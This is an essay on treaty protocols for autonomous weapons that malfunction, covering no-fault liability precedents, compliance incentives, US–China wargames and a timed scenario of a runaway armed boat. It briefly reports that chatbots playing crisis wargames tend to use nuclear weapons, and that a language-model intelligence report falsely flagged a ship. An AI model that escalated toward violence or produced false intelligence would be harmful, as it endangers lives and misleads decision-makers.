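Rules requiring payment without fault already exist for some dangerous civilian technologies. The 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The injured state has to show fault only for collisions in space, where both sides have accepted the dangers.

The convention's best-known test came after the Soviet Union lost control of Cosmos 954, a naval surveillance satellite with a small nuclear reactor on board. The satellite failed in January 1978 and broke up over north-western Canada on the 24th, scattering radioactive debris across a huge area. Canadian and American teams spent months searching for the debris.

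Canada claimed just over six million Canadian dollars, much less than the whole operation had cost. It based the claim on the convention and general international law. It also complained that Moscow had not warned it of the satellite's return and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor, which had made the search harder. In April 1981, the Soviet Union agreed to pay three million. The agreement did not state that the Soviet Union was liable.

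The Soviet Union's payment to Canada for the 1978 crash of the satellite Cosmos 954 is evidence that a state can obtain money from a rival nuclear power for an accident without proving fault, even during the Cold War. But the settlement took more than three years and produced about half the claim. Nobody had died, and the Space Liability Convention covers death, injury and damage to property, so the two states could argue over whether it covered the cost of cleaning up an almost empty wilderness. A protocol for autonomous weapons should state that the neighbour can recover the cost of searching, clearing explosives and checking for other drones.

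States have also paid after military accidents while denying legal liability. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the victims of the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down. After bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, it paid China $4.5 million for the dead and injured and agreed to pay $28 million for the building. A clause that separates payment from guilt would follow this practice.

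Liability without fault suits software particularly well, because fault is so hard to prove from outside. Suppose a security update costs $2 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $100 million accident from 5% to 2%. An owner that always pays for accidents saves an expected $3 million a year by installing it, so the update is worthwhile. Now suppose the owner pays only if the neighbour proves carelessness, and the neighbour can do so in one case out of four. Without the update, the owner expects to pay

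0.05 × 0.25 × $100 million = $1.25 million

a year, which is less than the update costs. An owner that thought only about money would leave the flaw open.

An owner that must pay whenever it admits a drone is its own may prefer to deny it, as both possible owners did after the Zagreb crash. The protocol could reduce this temptation by making an owner that concealed what it knew pay more, for example double the damage. Armed forces would also refuse to pay for every misfire in a war, so the duty to pay should lapse when full-scale fighting begins. A neighbour whose jamming sent the drone into its own village should not collect the full amount. The space convention has a comparable exception for damage that the claimant caused intentionally or through gross negligence.

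The neighbour may also want more than money. Under the Commission's articles, a state that has committed a wrongful act must stop it and make good the injury through restitution, compensation or an acknowledgement such as an apology. If circumstances require, it must also offer assurances that the act won't happen again. After a second crossing by the same type of drone, the neighbour could reasonably ask the state to fix the fault and share the test results before the drones return.

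### If the protocol is only political

Most of these rules would not apply to the promises in a purely political protocol. The neighbour couldn't demand compensation for a late call or take countermeasures. Countermeasures are non-violent steps, such as suspending a trade agreement, that are normally unlawful but allowed in response to a breach of international law. The neighbour could still respond in unfriendly but lawful ways, such as expelling diplomats.

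Under the general law, the owner would still have to respect the neighbour's territory, and the warning duty from the Corfu Channel case might still apply. A political text could also help a lawyer show what both sides regarded as reasonable care. For example, if both governments had declared that one minute was enough time to call, an owner that took an hour would find it harder to argue that the delay was normal.

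Governments can also bind themselves without signing anything. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held that France's public statements about ending atmospheric nuclear tests had created a legal obligation. The court looked for an intention to be bound, so states that want a purely political protocol should say so in the text.

The legal difference may matter less than it appears to, since even a treaty doesn't guarantee that a court can hear a dispute. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and many armed rivals haven't. In practice, compliance with either kind of protocol depends mainly on whether the state that owns the weapon wants to comply.

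### Keeping the promise under pressure

One reason to comply is reciprocity. The owner reports its failures because it wants its neighbour to report too. Suppose having the protocol is worth 10 points a year to the owner, and hiding a failure tonight would be worth 30, because it would avoid embarrassment and protect a military secret. If the neighbour discovers the deception, the protocol ends. Let *δ* be the chance each year that the relationship lasts another year. The protocol's future value is then

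10 × *δ* / (1 − *δ*).

This is 90 points at *δ* = 0.9, which makes honesty clearly better, but only about 23 at *δ* = 0.7, where hiding the failure is better. Reciprocity therefore weakens in a crisis, when governments start to doubt that cooperation will last another year.

Concern for reputation weakens less as a reason to follow the protocol, because allies and arms customers also notice when a state lies about its weapon. But a government that thinks it is about to fight for its survival won't worry much about customers.

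Fear of war, by contrast, gives an owner more reason to warn as relations worsen. In a calm month, a silent drone might have one chance in a thousand of starting a war, and in the week of the mountain incident perhaps one in ten. If a warning halves the danger, it reduces the chance of war a hundred times as much in the crisis as in the calm month. When relations are worst, an owner that doesn't want war therefore has more reason to keep the duty to warn than any other duty.

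The duty to pay has no such support, because a payment made eight months later comes too late to prevent a war. The parties could deal with this by setting money aside in advance. When the United States and Iran settled the embassy hostage crisis in 1981, they put $1 billion of Iranian money into an account at a third country's bank to pay awards to American claimants, and Iran had to top it up if it fell below $500 million. The two states kept this system working for years without diplomatic relations. A fund for stray drones could be far smaller.

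Other agreements fit this pattern fairly well. When Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in February 2023, it stopped the inspections and data exchanges but said it would keep notifying the United States of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement. A missed notice could lead to a fatal mistake, so Russia had its own reasons to continue. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear installations every January since 1992, including in 2002, when their armies were massed along the border. The exchange requires little of either country, and each country's list helps protect its own sites from attack.

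India also shows how a state can suspend a binding, long-standing obligation. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 had lasted through several wars with Pakistan. In April 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir, India announced that it was putting the treaty in abeyance, although the text doesn't let one party suspend it alone. The treaty's obligations fell more heavily on India, which controls the upstream rivers, and suspending it was a visible way to punish Pakistan.

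A government could treat the protocol the same way. Refusing to take a neighbour's calls is an easy and public way to show anger, as the unanswered calls to Beijing suggest. Drafters can make refusal less attractive by having duty officers run the warning system without ministers and by keeping it out of communiqués, so that a leader gains little by announcing that it has stopped.

The pressure on individuals may be harder to deal with. A government may benefit from sending an honest notice, while the colonel whose unit lost the drone expects it to end their career. The protocol can require standing orders that punish silence more severely than losing the drone, and the automatic first alert would take the decision away from the colonel. An owner that had already decided to attack would ignore these measures, and the neighbour would then have to rely on the rule that lets its officer shoot.

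## Rehearsing the protocol

A duty officer who has never filled in the notice form will probably make mistakes the first time they need it in a real crisis. A rehearsal can find those mistakes early and show whether the rules make sense to people under pressure. The exercises described below tested parts of the problem, mostly with senior officials and experts as players.

### The CNAS exercise

Shugart tried out his proposed measures in a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through a crisis instead of moving real forces. CNAS held it in Washington shortly after August 2023, when the Pentagon announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. One participant described the day in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that had helped pay for the project. The listed players included serving and former American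 officials, senior officers, diplomats, academics and staff from leading AI companies, but no Chinese officials.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, ran the game, which was set in 2030. In the scenario, China is holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, a disputed group in the South China Sea. The United States sends a carrier strike group to support the Philippines, and both sides fill the area with uncrewed boats, aircraft and mini-submarines. The players split into groups and worked out how the crisis might unfold, depending on which measures the two countries had adopted beforehand.

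Shugart concluded that such measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, and that uncrewed vehicles might help keep a crisis stable by offering a "half-rung" of escalation without loss of life. Breaking Defense reported that the players still thought the United States and its allies should adopt the measures, even if China refused to adopt them or cheated.

Both accounts describe a crowded standoff without mentioning a weapon that failed. The exercise is therefore discouraging evidence about rules for routine encounters, such as passing distances and radio frequencies, but weaker evidence about a duty to report a lost weapon, which governments have more reason to honor when war is close. One participant thought people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before, so there was little earlier work to check the result against.

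### The RAND wargame

An older game makes the loss of machines look less harmless. RAND, an American research organisation, reported it in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. China faced the United States and Japan in a future East Asia where all of them relied heavily on AI. A 2020 article from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, sets out the moves:

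1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. An American cyberattack cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from China's AI decision-support system, but the carrier was too old-fashioned for this to matter much.
2. The United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences on full autonomy. China only watched.
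3. China's AI sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The Americans could not see the point of it, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. The allies sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
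6. China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which took casualties and withdrew. China declared victory, and the American side said it would next have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

No weapon malfunctioned in any of these moves. The Chinese side may have thought that sinking an uncrewed ship and shooting down uncrewed aircraft carried little risk, but the allies responded by killing a crew, so Shugart's "half-rung" lasted two moves.

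RAND attributed much of the escalation to how each side combined people and machines. Escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, as on the allied side. It is most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as on the Chinese side. But the allies' caution put them at a disadvantage, because China chose when to escalate and they could only respond.

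RAND also found that players signaled resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. Commanders who want to look determined therefore have another reason to switch off a harmless fallback before fighting begins.

### Games in which a weapon does fail

The Hoover Institution ran a game in autumn 2025 that comes much closer to the mountain case. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing it in Washington with congressional-style staffers and China specialists from both parties. They played Chinese generals advising Xi Jinping during a crisis over Taiwan in May 2026. The Hoover Institution (2023) had used a similar setting, then three years in the future, in an earlier player brief.

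The generals had to decide whether to switch on an AI system that coordinated the defences of every Chinese ship in the area. It had reached 95% accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. If that means one judgement in 20 is wrong, the system would more likely than not make a mistake within its first 14. Keating's group switched it on but required a person to give the final order to fire. Every other group also kept a person in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. A few days later in the script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans on a US vessel. American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and the United States and China came close to war.

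The malfunction was scripted, so the game can't show how likely one is. But it does begin at the point where a failure protocol would have to work, when people are already dead and a rival government has no reason to believe it was an accident. An obvious next step would be to give only half the groups a signed notice and a waiting period, then compare how many teams on the American side recommend retaliation in each half.

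Americans played the Chinese generals in Keating's role-play. Role-plays that bring Chinese and American experts together are harder to learn about, partly by the organisers' choice. R. David Edelman, who takes part in the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial talks give governments "total deniability" about the outcome.

One such role-play became public through DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). In the scenario, one fictional country's weapon kills another country's pilot, and the weapon's owner has to show that an algorithm was at fault. A former senior American official who took part said the players soon saw that when relations are as tense as those between China and the United States, "nobody's going to believe either side". The official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants,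 who had preferred to discuss broad principles.

The group then drafted standards for investigating accidents. Neither country would let the other lead an inquiry into a weapon it had fielded itself, so the standards were meant to assure each side that the other would find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until engineers had fixed it. The group was further from agreeing on acceptable failure rates. A Chinese official once suggested a safety level of 75%, possibly as a joke, but the Americans did not find it funny. All of this is one American's recollection, and the Chinese players may remember it differently.

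### What a game with few players can show

Games are good at revealing problems that the drafters missed. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, observed that nobody can draw up a list of things that would never occur to them, and RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) cites him in explaining what makes a good game. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an online security magazine, part of the value of a game played only once or twice lies in how the players reach their decisions. If three captains in a row misread field 6 of the notice form, that is enough evidence to justify rewriting the field.

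Games played by only a few groups can't show how often something would happen. Suppose five groups play the Hoover game and all five keep a person in the loop. If only 55% of all such groups would make that choice, all five would still make it about one time in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). So the result is consistent with anything from just over half of groups making that choice to nearly all of them.

More players help only if the organisers keep the conditions constant. CSIS's *Tabletop Exercise Takeaways* covers eight sessions with nearly 150 people, but CSIS designed them for discussion, not to produce repeatable data. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested specific hypotheses about cyber operations and nuclear weapons with 580 players. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that randomly varied what experienced officials knew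 about a rival's military AI. The rival's level of AI had no observable effect on the officials' strategy. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on a failure protocol.

Simulated players cost less than human ones. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional US–China crisis. But Schneider told Keating that popular chatbots tend to use nuclear weapons in these games, and other researchers have made models less aggressive by changing their instructions. A thousand simulated captains could help find gaps in a protocol, but they are poor evidence of what a real captain would do.

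The choice of players also matters. In RAND's current Day After AGI series, players simulate a meeting of the most senior American security officials, which suits the question of whether to retaliate. But a failure protocol starts with a lieutenant looking at a frozen screen, so the game should include that lieutenant or someone with the same job.

### Fifty minutes in a disputed strait

Drafters can usefully rehearse a protocol with a clock and a chart. Suppose two rival navies have adopted the mountain protocol almost unchanged. In a strait that both states claim, an armed uncrewed boat stops responding to its operators' commands and heads at 30 knots for a rival warship 25 nautical miles away. If the warship stays where it is, the boat will reach it in 50 minutes. The warship's guns can reliably hit a small boat at six miles, and this boat will be that close at minute 38. The captain wants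 it stopped before it comes within two miles, which it will do at minute 46.

If everyone does their job, the response runs like this:

| Minute | Miles left | Rule that applies | Who decides | What that person knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | Fallback: disarm and stop within two minutes | Nobody; engineers chose the setting earlier | The operators know only that the link is dead. |
| 3 | 23.5 | Short alert to the other navy | The owner's duty officer | The boat has not stopped. The cause is unknown. |
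| 7 | 21.5 | Right to intercept; no strikes on the owner's other forces or bases for an hour | The warship's captain, and the fleet commander for any strike | The signed notice matches the radar, but it could be a lie. |
| 10 | 20 | Recall of similar boats | The owner's duty officer | Six others of this type are at sea. |
| 38 | 6 | Interception | The captain | Whether the boat has stopped |

Two faults in the protocol's text appear before the cause of the incident matters. First, the border protocol requires a call about a lost link when a weapon is ten minutes from the line. If the same rule were applied to a ship, no call would be due until minute 40. A separate clause requires notice within a minute of the fallback failing, and a tired duty officer could follow the wrong rule. Second, the owner consented in advance to interception only on the other party's "side of the line", and this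 strait has no agreed line. The captain can still fire in self-defence, but the legality of doing so would be easier to dispute. The consent should cover any place where the boat threatens a ship.

Unlike the gunners in the mountains, the captain can move away. If the warship turns directly away at 20 knots at minute 7, the boat gains on it at only ten knots and needs more than two hours to catch up. But in a disputed strait, turning away can look like giving up a territorial claim, so the clause that protects both sides' claims should also cover evasion.

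The captain should sink the boat if it keeps coming, whatever the cause, so the three versions below differ mainly in the other decisions.

### First version: a software fault

A faulty update has made the boat take the warship for its own support vessel. Instead of stopping, it is trying to come alongside.

At minute 12, an engineer at the manufacturer recognises the behaviour from a test and knows which boats received the update, but has nobody to call. The duty officer, who has the authority to recall boats, doesn't have that information. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, describes an "expertise-authority gap" of this kind, in which companies and universities hold much of the knowledge about advanced AI while governments manage the crises. Adding an engineer to the duty roster would be an inexpensive remedy. Until that happens, the duty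 officer should recall all six boats.

At minute 15, with 17.5 miles left, the owner offers to send a helicopter to sink its own boat. Under the protocol, the owner's forces must keep away unless the other side agrees. The captain knows the helicopter might help or might be the real attack, and the protocol doesn't specify whether a captain may accept the offer or has to ask the fleet commander. The captain's guns can sink the boat at minute 38, so the captain should probably refuse.

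At minute 25, the fleet commander receives an intelligence summary, written by a language model, which reports six more boats moving in formation. These are actually the recalled boats going home. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) relays a CNN report of a similar error in spring 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command reportedly used a language model to produce a report which falsely said that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept it. In the strait, the one-hour limit holds only if the commander checks the summary against radar and the positions in the owner's notice. Drills can make this check a habit, since the protocol can't force the commander to do it.

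The captain sinks the boat soon after minute 38. The owner already has the other six in port and can start looking for the fault.

### Second version: takeover by a third party

An intruder controls the boat and feeds its operators a false track, so their screens show it on patrol. The owner's side doesn't know anything is wrong, so it sends no alert at minute 3.

The warship's side has to start the procedure, and it calls at minute 9, when the boat is 20.5 miles away. The owner's duty officer looks at the screen and replies, honestly and with a valid signature, that the boat is where it should be. The captain has an authentic message that contradicts the radar, and a poorly trained staff might lose ten minutes over this. The protocol should rank a radar track above any message and require the owner to check the boat's position by some means other than the boat's own reports.

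At minute 15, a patrol aircraft finds only open water at the reported position, and the duty officer sends the first alert. The one-hour limit on strikes therefore runs until minute 75.

The standard notice includes a request that the other side not jam while the owner tries to regain control, which is bad advice in this case. Jamming might cut the intruder's link, and the boat would then stop if its fallback is still intact. The duty officer doesn't yet know that the boat has been hijacked and so has no reason to withdraw the request. It would be better for the request to expire automatically after five minutes.

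The recall is even riskier, because it goes through the system the intruder has entered. The duty officer should send it by a second route and report a boat as lost unless an aircraft or radar has confirmed its position.

The protocol is weakest after the captain sinks the boat. At minute 75 the fleet commander is free to recommend a strike, but finding the intruder may take weeks. If the third party wanted a war, the two governments have to agree to extend the waiting period while knowing little more than they did at minute 15.

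### Third version: an attack disguised as a fault

A senior commander on the owner's side has ordered the attack and hidden the order from the duty room. The duty officer therefore sends the alert at minute 3 in good faith, and the captain receives the same notice as in the first version.

At minute 20, the owner opens the mission file it sealed before the boat left port. The file shows an innocent patrol because the senior commander submitted it to cover the attack, so the other side's fleet commander should give it little weight.

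The critical message arrives at minute 36, when the boat is seven miles away. It carries two approvals. According to the message, the operators have regained control, the boat will stop within three minutes, and the warship should hold its fire. An honest owner might send the same words. The captain can safely watch until minute 39, when the boat will be 5.5 miles away, because there are still seven minutes in which to shoot. The protocol should let only the boat's own movement suspend the right to fire, because the attack could succeed if a message from the owner were enough.

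If the warship's captain sinks the autonomous boat, the attacker loses one boat but learns when the warship opens fire. The protocol doesn't prevent this, but its rule on repeated incidents makes it harder to do every month. If the boat gets through and kills sailors, the waiting period may end immediately, depending on the casualty limit.

### A checklist for judging a draft

A reader with a draft protocol in hand can learn a good deal from five things.

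- It requires routine test calls, at random hours, on the line that would carry a real notice. If one side answers 52 weekly calls in a row on time, the other can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of calls would fail, at least while relations are calm. The US–China defence line, for which Karson and Koh report a 48-hour notice requirement, would be useless to the captain in the strait.
- It names duty officers for every shift, with deputies, and gives them written authority to send notices and consent to an interception. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contact points, which is a reasonable minimum if somebody is awake at each of them.
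- It provides for unannounced drills in which the line goes dead, a signature fails or a false report arrives. Every drill message needs an unmistakable label. In January 2018, a drill recording in Hawaii included the words "this is not a drill". An employee believed it and sent a missile warning to phones across the state, and officials took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones.
- It fixes the date of an annual review, at which both sides compare call logs and drill results. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, find that Washington and Beijing can sustain talks when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both see some value in them. Preparation matters too. Ryan Hass of Brookings calls the official US–China talks on AI under the Biden administration "shambolic", because the two sides arrived with different expectations.
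- It shows no signs of existing only on paper. Bad signs include a blank annex where the phone numbers should be, officers on watch who have never seen the form, and calls that stop whenever relations get worse. A record of drills that never found a fault is another, because real drills nearly always find something.
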